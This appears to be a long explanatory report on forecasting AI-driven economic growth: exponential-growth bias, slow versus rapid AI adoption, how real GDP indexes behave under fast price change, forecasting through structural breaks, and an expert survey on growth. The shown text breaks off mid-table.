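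In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, presented as a pollution index for five successive years, and asked them to estimate the value five years later. If growth continues at the same rate, the answer is about 22,000. In tests like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The errors were larger for faster-growing series. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the answers, and Wagenaar and Timmers reported in 1978 that showing people more data points didn't help either.

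The bias also affects decisions about money. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Stango and Zinman used American surveys that asked people how much they would expect to repay on a $1,000 purchase over twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who repays $100 a month is charged a rate of about 35%, not the 20% suggested by $200 of interest on $1,000, because the borrower pays back part of the loan every month and owes the full amount only at the start. Nearly all households guessed too low. Those with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists accounted for many other differences between households. In a 2016 study, Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and estimated that about a third ignored compounding altogether.

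Lammers, Crusius and Gast found in March 2020 that Americans saw the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear. Participants warned about this mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more willing to support social distancing. This is more encouraging than the result from 1975, although the improvement came in a short online study and may not last.

*How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested different ways of presenting the same epidemic. About a thousand cases become about a million in thirty days if they grow by 26% a day, but about 13,000 if they grow by 9%. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases the slower growth would avoid. They did better when the researchers described growth by its doubling time. When the question was how much time measures that slow the growth would gain, the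 median answer was correct.

These experiments mostly use steady growth rates, so they don't show how people would cope with a rising one. In the example economy, a person who sees output rise from 1.22 to 1.52 in year 4 and adds the same amount twice more expects 2.10 at the end of year 6. Someone who compounds correctly at year 4's rate of 24% expects 2.33. The actual figure is 4.40, so compounding correctly removes only a tenth of the error. A forecaster with a spreadsheet can therefore avoid exponential growth bias and still miss most of the acceleration. The bias probably matters more for voters and managers, who have to decide whether a forecast deserves their attention.

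### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, to show what it would be like to make decisions at that pace. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts around seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he and the others would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

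MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would speed up while people kept thinking and talking at their current speed. If people also became ten times faster, the same events would just happen sooner. The other version of their thought experiment keeps the century at its normal length but has everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The US Food and Drug Administration is a recent example of an institution that couldn't hurry. In 2020 its advisers met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. The rule gives the public time to prepare, which is sensible in normal times, but the notice period doesn't get shorter when more can happen in 15 days.

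A century of technological progress in a decade would mean less economic growth than it might seem. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technological progress raised average incomes by about 1% a year over the past century, enough to multiply them by 2.7. If all of that progress reached the economy within ten years, incomes would rise by about 10% a year, well below the usual threshold for explosive growth. They don't predict even that rate, because new technology takes time to spread. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy does a similar calculation but counts all growth in income per person, about 2% a year. On his figures, ten years of 20% growth would bring about 90 years of progress. He puts the chance of explosive growth after AI has spread through the economy at 10% to 20%.

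In August 2026 MacAskill also bet the economist Benjamin Moll that American real GDP per person would rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which records the terms, he stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, so the bet breaks even at a probability of 20%. GDP per person has to be 15% above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier, which rules out most rebounds from recessions. Two other people joined MacAskill's side and one joined Moll's, for a total of $60,000 against $240,000. The extreme scenario would win MacAskill the bet four years before the deadline. But he could lose and still be right about the compressed century if the technology arrived and the economy was slow to use it.

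### Slow adoption as a speed limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that kind of delay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt even very good technology slowly. They distinguish between the invention of a method, its development into a product, and its spread through society. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates the stages with lawyers. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

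Diffusion takes longest because firms have to reorganise. Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large productivity gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around a small motor on each machine. Narayanan also thinks slow adoption will hold back the technology itself. Developers have already used most of what AI can learn from the internet, so further progress has to come from experience in real work, which AI gets only as people adopt it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

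Moll is sceptical for related reasons. Nolan describes an essay in which Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. They point out that the world would have to grow 16.6% a year to become ten times richer in 15 years, and that the same rate would make it a hundred times richer in 30. The extreme scenario also reaches that rate in 2029, but it includes only one year of such growth. Moll thinks explosive growth would require AI to spread far faster than earlier technologies, along with strong demand for whatever it makes cheap, enough total demand to absorb the extra output, no major cyber incidents, and automated AI research.

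He suspects that people in the AI industry generalise from their own part of the economy, as German industrialists did when they predicted disaster if Russian gas stopped in 2022. The industrialists were wrong because German firms and households found substitutes for Russian gas much faster than the industrialists had expected. The comparison is therefore a good reason to be cautious about insiders' predictions, but it doesn't support the claim that adaptation is slow.

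One reply to the slow-adoption argument is that some kinds of progress may not depend on adoption. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside its own laboratory. The laboratory uses what it invents, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to reorganise. If research needs little experience of the outside world, capability can accelerate while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

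A second reply is that AI could run new firms from the start, without waiting for old ones to change. In the Anthropic survey, 52% of American adults expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 19% thought it already could. The survey measured only opinion, and new firms also take time to grow. If firms without staff began with 0.1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would take nine years to reach half of it. Doubling every three months would shorten that to a little over two years, but would be possible only in markets where suppliers, regulators and customers could keep up.

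AI might also help existing institutions decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments start using AI now for forecasting, checking claims and negotiating agreements. Saving time matters most when growth is accelerating. If AI cut the time needed to make the law begun in year 4 from three years to two, the economy would grow by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.6 before the law took effect. But AI can shorten drafting more easily than debates, public notices and elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human thought to remain a bottleneck, and they worry that officials may struggle to choose between conflicting advice from different AI systems.

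### Adoption in 2026

Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect about 14% of all human tasks, and that people used it for about a tenth of that work in mid-2026, or about 1.4% of all work. The 14% is deliberately low, and the tenth is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys, in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. In the extreme scenario, the share of all work for which people use AI reaches 30% three and a half years later, doubling every nine or ten months. In the modest scenario, it doubles about every 28 months. The table gives the path of each scenario, calculated from the curves in the paper.

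| Share of human work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The scenarios are only one percentage point apart at the start of 2027, and existing measurements are much less precise than that. Narayanan cites an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That range would cover all three scenarios at the start of 2027, and a year later it would be just narrow enough to distinguish the modest path from the extreme one. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI is spreading, which seems about right if nothing else disturbs the data.

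More recent figures come from Ramp, which tracks business spending on AI through cards and invoices. Nolan reports that 56.1% of businesses in its index paid for AI tools in August 2026, only 0.4 percentage points more than in July. The share of businesses that pay for AI has become a poor measure of how quickly they are adapting to it, so this small rise is weak evidence for the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A company counts once whether it buys one subscription or hands half its work to AI. More than half of these businesses already pay, so most of any further rise in use has to come from companies using AI more.

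Spending isn't a reliable measure of use either. According to Ramp, the price of a million tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI services are priced) fell by 41% between March and August, so companies could have used about two thirds more AI for the same money. Spending per employee fell by nearly 10% among the heaviest corporate users, yet Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, says businesses are using more tokens. He also believes AI companies have not yet built a product, apart from coding tools, that makes most office workers much more productive.

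The evidence so far fits slow adoption in most of the economy and fast adoption inside AI laboratories. OpenAI increased its computing power for AI coding a hundredfold in six months, which is far faster than an ordinary company changes. The 2026 data don't show the economy as a whole changing at the speed the extreme scenario needs, but they wouldn't look very different yet if that scenario were under way.

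Waiting for clearer data also leaves institutions less time to adapt. If the scenarios become distinguishable around the start of 2028, a law that takes three years to prepare and pass would come into force in 2031. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would already have reached 11.9% in 2030. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would then take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. The country could afford this because GDP would be a third larger, but lawmakers would have to agree on the rules before they knew whether anyone would need them. American states already have rules of this kind, which extend unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment passes a set level.

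## What GDP growth means when prices and products change very quickly

To calculate real GDP, statisticians add up very different things, such as tonnes of wheat and hours of legal advice, by valuing them in money. The total depends on which year's prices they use. This choice makes little difference at ordinary growth rates, but when prices change very quickly, the same economy can show growth of 4% or 198% depending on the year chosen.

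### Three growth rates from the same data

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles GDP for the United States, and BEA's *Estimating Methods* gives the formulas. Let p₀ and q₀ be the price and quantity of a product in the first year, and p₁ and q₁ the price and quantity in the second. Σ means adding up over all products. Real output then grows by a factor of

- L = Σp₀q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀ at old prices (the Laspeyres index)
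- P = Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₀ at new prices (the Paasche index)
- F = √(L × P) as a compromise (the Fisher index)

BEA calculates F for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the yearly factors together, which is called chaining. Until 1996 it valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. It had to choose a new base year about every five years, and each new base changed the growth rates of decades long past.

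Suppose an economy produces only food and computing. Food output stays at 98 units and its price stays at 1. Computing output rises from 2 units to 200 in a year, while its price falls from 1 to 0.02.

| Prices used | First year's output | Second year's output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 98 + 2 = 100 | 98 + 200 = 298 | 198% |
| New | 98 + 0.04 = 98.04 | 98 + 4 = 102 | 4% |
| Fisher | | √(2.98 × 1.04) = 1.76 times the first year's | 76% |

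All three calculations are correct. Each of the 198 extra units of computing is worth 1 at old prices, which buyers paid when computing was scarce, and 0.02 at new prices, which they pay now that it is plentiful. The benefit to buyers probably lies between the two, since a person who would pay 1 for the second unit would pay less for the hundredth. The Fisher index averages the two answers, which works well when they are close together.

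National practice also varies. In its guidance, the IMF prefers the Fisher index but accepts a chained index at old prices as an alternative. Two countries with this economy could both follow the guidance, yet one could report growth of 76% and the other 198%.

### Why the speed causes the disagreement

Statisticians could narrow the gap by updating prices more often. The next table assumes that they chain the index at shorter intervals and that computing's price and quantity both change at a steady percentage rate through the year.

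| Price updates in the year | Growth at old prices | Growth at new prices | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198% | 4% | 76% |
| 2 | 48% | 6% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 9% | 17% |
| 12 | 17% | 12% | 14% |
| Continuous | 14% | 14% | 14% |

With continuously updated weights, total output's growth rate at each moment is the average of the products' growth rates, weighted by their current shares of spending. Computing grows a hundredfold, but its share of spending rises only from 2% to 3.9%, so total output grows by 14%.

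If the same change takes twenty years and statisticians update prices once a year, computing grows by 26% a year and its price falls by 18% a year, roughly what people expect from electronics. Total growth over the twenty years is 16% at old prices, 13% at new prices and 14% by the Fisher formula. Annual chaining is good enough for an economy that takes twenty years to change this much. If the same change happens in a single year, annual chaining gives a growth figure more than five times as high.

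The difference could decide the bet between MacAskill and Moll, which depends on whether American real GDP per person rises by 15% within a year. With a constant population, MacAskill would win in this economy if growth were measured with an annual Fisher index, but narrowly lose if it were measured with a continuous one. BEA calculates quarterly changes with quarterly weights, but then adjusts them to agree with the annual index.

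More frequent updating only partly solves the problem, because the result also depends on the order in which prices and quantities change. Suppose the price of computing falls to 0.02 before anybody buys more of it, and use then rises to 200 units. Even a continuously updated index shows growth of 4%. If use rises first and then the price falls, the index shows 198%. Neither order is realistic, but the starting and final prices and quantities are the same in both cases.

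Trammell (2026) explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real GDP avoids this problem in general only if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that people spend the same proportion of their income on each product however rich they become. Actual tastes are not homothetic, since a billionaire spends a far smaller share of income on food than a poor family does.

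### Products without an earlier price

The food and computing example leaves out new products. An index at old prices can't value a product that nobody sold in the first year. Statisticians usually add it after it goes on sale and count only later changes, so they miss the benefit of its arrival. If a buyer would have paid $100 for the first unit of something that costs $20, GDP includes the $20 but not the other $80 of benefit.

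The omission is largest for services that are free from the start, because a price of zero gives them a weight of zero. The advertising that pays for many of them affects GDP indirectly, through the prices of the advertised goods, but this effect needn't match what the service is worth to its users. Trammell describes a project called GDP-B that tries to measure the missing value by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free service. He thinks a perfect survey of this kind would solve the usual new-goods problem, although a real one depends on people giving sensible answers about things they have never had to pay for.

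Statisticians also have to decide how much of a price rise reflects better quality. The simplest method tracks the price of the same model from one period to the next. BEA warns that this method becomes less accurate when products' features and prices change rapidly. If every model disappeared from the shops within a few months, an annual survey would never find the same one twice. The hedonic method instead estimates what buyers pay for each feature. In an example from City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026), 10% more suction usually adds $10 to the price of a vacuum cleaner, so a $10 rise on a model with 10% more suction isn't inflation. The method needs a market in which buyers compare models with and without the feature, so it can't value a product unlike anything sold before.

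Artificial light is the classic example of how large these errors can become. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, priced light itself instead of the lamps and fuel used to produce it. A price index that tracks candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs separately can miss the saving when a household switches from one to the next. According to his efficiency figures, as listed by HumanProgress, a whale-fat candle gave 0.1 lumens per watt, an early gas lamp 0.25, an electric bulb of 1883 2.6 and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 68. Nordhaus found that conventional price indexes had understated the growth in light output by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the Industrial Revolution.

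Light is an extreme case, chosen because it is easy to measure in constant units. The error in GDP as a whole cannot be close to a thousandfold. Two studies from 2026 cover much more of the economy, and their results differ even on the direction of the error.

The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026) describes an index built from 5.1 million product listings in Sears catalogues. Language models extracted the details of each product, and the researchers estimated how those details affected prices. By their index, American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, or about 4.2% a year. Standard figures show 10.3-fold growth, or about 2.6% a year. City Journal reports that $5.98 would buy a plaid gingham dress in 1922, a silk and wool one with embroidered sleeves in 1925, and an ornate all-silk one in 1928. The study covers goods but not services, and changes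 in a catalogue's wording may partly reflect changes in salesmanship.

Argente, Hsieh and Lee (2026), in *Inferring Prices from Quantities*, estimated inflation from the quantities people bought between 1959 and 2019. They found that it was 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points a year higher than in an index that approximates the official one, which would mean official figures overstate real growth. The error was close to zero before statisticians began making hedonic adjustments. The missing quality adjustments had probably offset other errors, so correcting only one of them made the total error worse. Over the sixty years, an error of this size adds up to between 20% and 80% of real consumption.

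### How a booming sector can lose weight

A product's weight in GDP depends on how much people spend on it, and a steep fall in price can reduce spending even when people use much more of the product. In the example, the price of computing fell by 98% and use rose a hundredfold, so spending doubled. If use had risen only 25-fold, spending would have halved and computing's share would have fallen from 2% to 1%. A continuously updated index would then have shown growth of less than 5%.

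Light followed a similar path in Britain. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, light in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price, and each person used 6,500 times as much. GDP per person rose 15-fold over the same period. If the price figure excludes general inflation, spending on light per person roughly doubled, but light's share of income fell to about a seventh of what it had been. A hundredfold increase in lighting would therefore have added far less to GDP growth in 2000 than in 1800.

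A more recent example is the falling income share of computers in American business, which Jones attributes to rapid price declines. Early data on AI fit the pattern. In the Ramp figures for 2026, AI prices fell much faster than the heaviest business users' spending per employee. If both figures cover the same services and months, those users bought about 50% more AI for nearly 10% less money. These users aren't the whole market, and total spending may well have risen as more companies bought AI, so it is too early to say that AI's weight in GDP is shrinking.

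### When an invention slows measured growth

Better data could correct most of these errors, but Trammell argues that new products can reduce GDP growth even if statisticians measure everything perfectly.

His example starts with an economy that produces only food and whose GDP grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once quartets are established, their supply grows by only 1% a year. People already have plenty to eat, so they spend more and more of their income on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. They have all the food they would have had anyway, plus music, but real GDP eventually becomes far lower than if nobody had invented the quartet.

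This resembles the effect of weak links, where a slow task limits what the economy can already make, except that here the slow product is a pure gain. The mechanism could recur for as long as people keep inventing things.

In a more extreme example, GDP growth stays constant even though every product goes through a finite-time singularity, becoming free and unlimited on its own date. If i is the time left until a product's date, people buy only products with i below 1. Because nobody can enjoy unlimited amounts of any single product, buyers spend their money on the ones that are still scarce. In Trammell's model, a product's share of spending is proportional to −4i ln(i) and its quantity grows at a rate of −1/(i ln(i)). The product of these two expressions is always 4, so GDP grows at a constant rate of 4 per unit of time, which is 2% a year if the unit is 200 years.

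Books are the closest real example, since anyone can open unlimited free copies of *The Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books. Trammell tentatively guesses that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. His model doesn't prove this, because he chose its assumptions about tastes and technology to produce a clear result, but it does show that slow GDP growth doesn't have to mean slow technological progress.

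### Measuring well-being by the value of life

Nathan Rothschild, then the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today. No increase in the goods available in 1836 would have saved him. This example comes from *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026), as quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. The paper proposes a measure of well-being that includes inventions like antibiotics without requiring anyone to list them.

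The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job with one more death per 10,000 workers each year, the VSL is $10 million. In theory, the VSL equals the well-being a person expects from the rest of life, divided by the well-being that one more dollar would bring.

A rising VSL can therefore mean that life has become better or that an extra dollar matters less. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to tell these apart. People who lend at 5% although they discount the future by only 1% a year must expect a dollar to matter about 4% less to them next year. This gives

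growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the VSL + impatience − interest rate

The earlier formula predicted interest rates from an assumed fall in the value of an extra dollar. This section uses the same theory in reverse, inferring that fall from interest rates. This formula also needs no price index, because the VSL and the interest rate can both be measured in dollars that aren't adjusted for inflation.

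In the United States, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024. With 1% impatience and an average interest rate of 4.7%, lifetime well-being grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. If the VSL instead rises in proportion to income, the gain is about fivefold. Under the conventional method, which applies a fixed scale of satisfaction to real consumption, well-being only doubles.

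These results are fragile because a difference of one percentage point a year, compounded over 84 years, changes the answer by a factor of 2.3. The table shows how the fivefold estimate changes with different interest rates.

| Interest rate | Lifetime well-being in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point (the authors' choice) | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | 1.0 |
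| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the return on Treasury bills because investors accept a low return in exchange for safety and convenience. That adjustment is reasonable, but adding two points would remove nearly all of the difference from the conventional method.

The timing is also odd. In the sevenfold version, well-being grew by 10.1% a year in the 1940s and then fell by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, a period that includes the personal computer, the internet and much better medicine. A measure designed to detect the benefits of new products should have found some in those years. The fall may be an error from joining two sources, a study of census data for 1940–1980 and a government figure of $13.7 million for 2024. In an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell doubted that such an extension could show much, because methods of estimating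 the VSL give very different values.

People may also have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are, such as a loss of belief in heaven, or they may misjudge how dangerous a job is. Trammell takes the result as weak evidence for each of these explanations and for faster growth in well-being.

The method would probably be even harder to use during an economic explosion. If interest rates rose to 30% or 60%, the result would be a small difference between two very large numbers, one of which takes researchers years to estimate. The VSL also reflects what people expect from the rest of their lives, so it could fall during a boom if many feared a catastrophe. The proposal gives good reason to think conventional figures may miss a great deal, but it can't yet replace them.

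### What 30% growth would tell a reader

Suppose a statistical office announces that real GDP grew by 30% last year. Everyone might have 30% more of everything. Or output of a product that made up a tenth of spending might have quadrupled, while output of everything else, including food, housing and care, stayed the same. At old prices this also gives 30% growth, since 90 + 4 × 10 = 130. If the product's price fell by three quarters, growth would be 8% at new prices and 19% by the Fisher formula. A reader couldn't tell from the announcement alone which of these had happened, who received the gains or how much better off people were.

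Measured growth of 30% in a large economy would still be important news. It would mean that output of something people spend a lot on had risen enormously, and no plausible revision would reduce the figure to an ordinary growth rate. Low measured growth is weaker evidence that little has changed, because a reported 3% could also come from an economy with major technological advances in products that had become too cheap to carry much weight in GDP.

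GDP is also the right measure for some purposes. Taxes, wages and most debts are amounts of money, and nominal GDP, the total before any adjustment for prices, doesn't depend on an index formula. In the food and computing economy, it rises from 100 to 102. A 30% tax on all spending would raise 30.6 instead of 30, and a debt of 100 would fall from 100% of GDP to 98%. A finance minister who used the 76% growth figure to forecast revenue would greatly overestimate it. Central banks would also have difficulty, because they base their decisions on inflation, and the same data show prices falling by 2%, 42% or 66%, depending on the formula.

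Real GDP has a good record as a rough guide to living standards. Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* describes a broader measure that includes leisure, inequality and length of life. This measure is highly correlated with GDP per person across countries, although the two often differ greatly for individual countries. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, calls GDP a "pretty darn good baseline". Trammell agrees that people are usually better off in countries and decades with higher GDP, but those comparisons cover economies that had similar products or followed a single path of invention. They don't show that the faster-growing of two possible futures is better.

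Forecasters can therefore agree about every machine that AI will make possible and still disagree about GDP. A forecaster who expects people to want more of what they already buy, such as bigger houses and more travel, will forecast much faster growth than one who expects them to become satisfied with those things and spend their money on new services, time with other people or land by the sea, which no robot can produce.

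Trammell's own forecast covers a wide range. If machines do everything and nothing else is scarce, his central case is growth about a million to ten million times faster than today's, and his middle range runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. He bases the central case partly on the octopus, which can produce 250,000 offspring a year, because robots might one day reproduce at least as fast. He also sees a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as beaches or human company, holds growth to no more than ten times today's rate. He points out that if beaches were the limit, a government could make measured growth explode again by banning people from renting them out, though the ban would leave people worse off. Overall, he puts the chance that growth ever exceeds ten times today's rate at about one half.

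## Forecasting methods that allow for a sudden change in growth

A cruder model can forecast better than the one that fits past data best if every model is partly wrong and economies occasionally shift without warning. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) starts from these assumptions. Standard forecasting practice makes the stronger assumptions that the model describes the economy well and that the economy will work the same way throughout the forecast period. If both are true, the model with the best fit should also forecast best.

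### Why the errors keep the same sign

Leaving something out of a model doesn't by itself make its forecasts fail. Suppose growth depends on ten things and a forecaster knows about only six. The other four raise growth in some years and lower it in others, so leaving them out makes the forecast errors larger, but the errors still average out to zero. This is true even if a break changes the strength of all ten influences, as long as average growth stays the same.

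Serious forecast errors come from a change in the average, which Castle and colleagues call a location shift. If average growth moves from 3% to 30% and the forecaster keeps using 3%, the forecast is about 27 percentage points too low every year until the forecaster updates the average.

Many economic models also assume that growth tends to return to its average. Suppose that half of any gap between growth and its 3% average usually closes within a year, so the best forecast is halfway between last year's growth and 3%. If the average then rises to 30%, growth settles there, but the model keeps predicting a fall to 16.5%. Its forecast is 13.5 points too low every year, even though the model was exactly right before the shift. Hendry (2005) observes that after such a shift, forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data.

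A break in growth can look gradual. If the new average is 30% and growth closes half the remaining gap each year, it goes from 3% to 16.5%, 23.3% and 26.6%. Castle and colleagues expect most location shifts (changes in the average) to show up as curves like this, so a smooth rise in the data is not good evidence against a break.

### Starting again from the latest figure

The usual remedy is to rely less on the long-run average and more on the latest data. The simplest version forecasts that growth will be the same as last year. Intercept correction, a common practice, keeps the 3% model but adds last year's error to each new forecast, which gives the same result. A more aggressive version also assumes that growth will change by as much as it did last year.

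The table applies these methods to the example economy whose growth rate doubles every year. Each entry is actual growth minus the forecast made a year earlier, in percentage points.

| Year | Actual growth | Always 3% | Same as last year | Last year plus its latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 3 | 3 | – |
| 3 | 12% | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 24% | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 48% | 45 | 24 | 12 |
| 6 | 96% | 93 | 48 | 24 |

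The robust methods greatly reduce the errors, but every error is still positive and doubles each year. Averaging the three forecasts, another common remedy, gives an error of 55 points in year 6, which is worse than either robust method alone. Averaging helps when a break makes some forecasts too high and others too low, but here all three are too low.

These methods work much better after a single jump. If growth goes from 3% to 30% and stays there, the fixed forecast misses by 27 percentage points every year. The "same as last year" forecast misses by 27 points once and is then correct. The more aggressive method misses by 27 points, then overshoots by 27 because it adds another 27-point jump, and is correct from the third year. A forecaster who assumed the growth rate always changes by the same factor would predict the example economy perfectly from year 3, but would predict 300% after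 a jump from 3% to 30%.

Castle and colleagues compare robust methods to insurance, because the methods are less accurate in years without a break. Suppose growth averages 3% and varies independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The typical error is 2 points for the fixed forecast, 2.8 for "same as last year" and 4.9 for the aggressive version. Whether robust methods are worth using depends on how often breaks happen and how large they are, which is hard to know for a kind of break that has happened once or twice in history.

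Another weakness is that the latest figure is usually the least reliable. An error in it affects the forecast in the same way as a location shift. If a statistical office first reports 5% growth and later revises it to 3%, a forecaster who used the first figure has built an error of two percentage points into next year's forecast.

Robust methods are also mainly useful for the near future. At the end of year 3, the example economy has a size of 1.22 and has just grown by 12%. Extending that rate for three more years gives a forecast of 1.72, and the aggressive method gives 2.33, but the actual size is 4.40. Governments and power companies need forecasts for many years ahead, and restarting from the latest figure removes only part of the error that far out.

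### One forecast, two futures

None of these methods can predict a jump before it starts, because past data show no sign of it. A forecaster who thinks a jump is possible can estimate its probability and combine forecasts with and without the jump, weighted by that probability.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that output grows by 2% a year for the next ten years and a 10% chance that it grows by 30% a year. Output ends up at either 1.22 or 13.8 times its present level. The median is 1.22, because that outcome has more than half the probability. The mean is 0.9 × 1.22 + 0.1 × 13.8, or 2.48, which is equivalent to steady growth of 9.5% a year. Averaging the two growth rates, weighted by probability, instead gives 4.8% a year, or 1.60 times the present level after ten years.

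| Chance of 30% growth | Median output after ten years | Mean output | Steady growth equivalent to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.34 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1.22 | 2.48 | 9.5% |
| 49% | 1.22 | 7.38 | 22.1% |
| 51% | 13.8 | 7.63 | 22.5% |

The median does not change until the probability of the boom passes one half. The mean changes whenever that probability does, but it is a level of output that nobody expects to see. An electricity company that built enough capacity for output of 2.48 would have far too much in nine cases out of ten and far too little in the tenth. It would probably do better to build for 1.22 and prepare sites and permits that it could use quickly if the boom came.

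Mean output can also appear to accelerate smoothly even though growth is constant in both futures. Its growth rate rises from 4.8% in the first year to 16% in the tenth and 28% in the twentieth, because the boom makes up more and more of the average. A chart of expected output could therefore show a gentle upward bend that occurs in neither future.

More than half of the mean of 2.48 comes from a future with a 10% probability, so the mean is very sensitive to assumptions about that future. If the boom lasted five years and growth then returned to 2%, the mean after ten years would be 1.51. Publishing both futures with their probabilities is therefore more useful than publishing any single number calculated from them.

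### What the experts expect

The survey by Karger and colleagues comes close to doing this for American growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Most of the 4,866 experts they invited did not take part. Only two of the economists were from the group they had classed as well known, though they reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

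Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a decent literature review and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and can control robots in almost any home or factory.

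An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions did not cover how widely people would use it.

The table shows each group's average probabilities and its median forecast of annual GDP growth in 2045–2049.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth if slow | Growth if moderate | Growth if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
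| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

For 2025–2029, the economists' medians are 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Without assuming any scenario, they expect 2.5% in both periods.

Even if AI outperforms people at most kinds of work, the median economist expects slower growth than the 4.1% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The population grew faster in those years, so growth per person could still be higher than it was then. The economists' reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population and the time needed to build power plants and data centres. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the answers, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

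These medians don't show that a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of at least 10% a year in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid. The survey may also have missed some expectations of very fast growth, because it asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Someone who saw a 9% chance of 30% growth could have reported three ordinary numbers, because 30% would lie above their 90th percentile. When Karger and colleagues combined the answers into one distribution for each group, they fitted a bell curve to each person's growth forecasts and capped growth at 10%. These are sensible ways to stop a few extreme answers from dominating, but they make the survey a poor measure of how likely people think explosive growth is.

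### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
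| Disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% |
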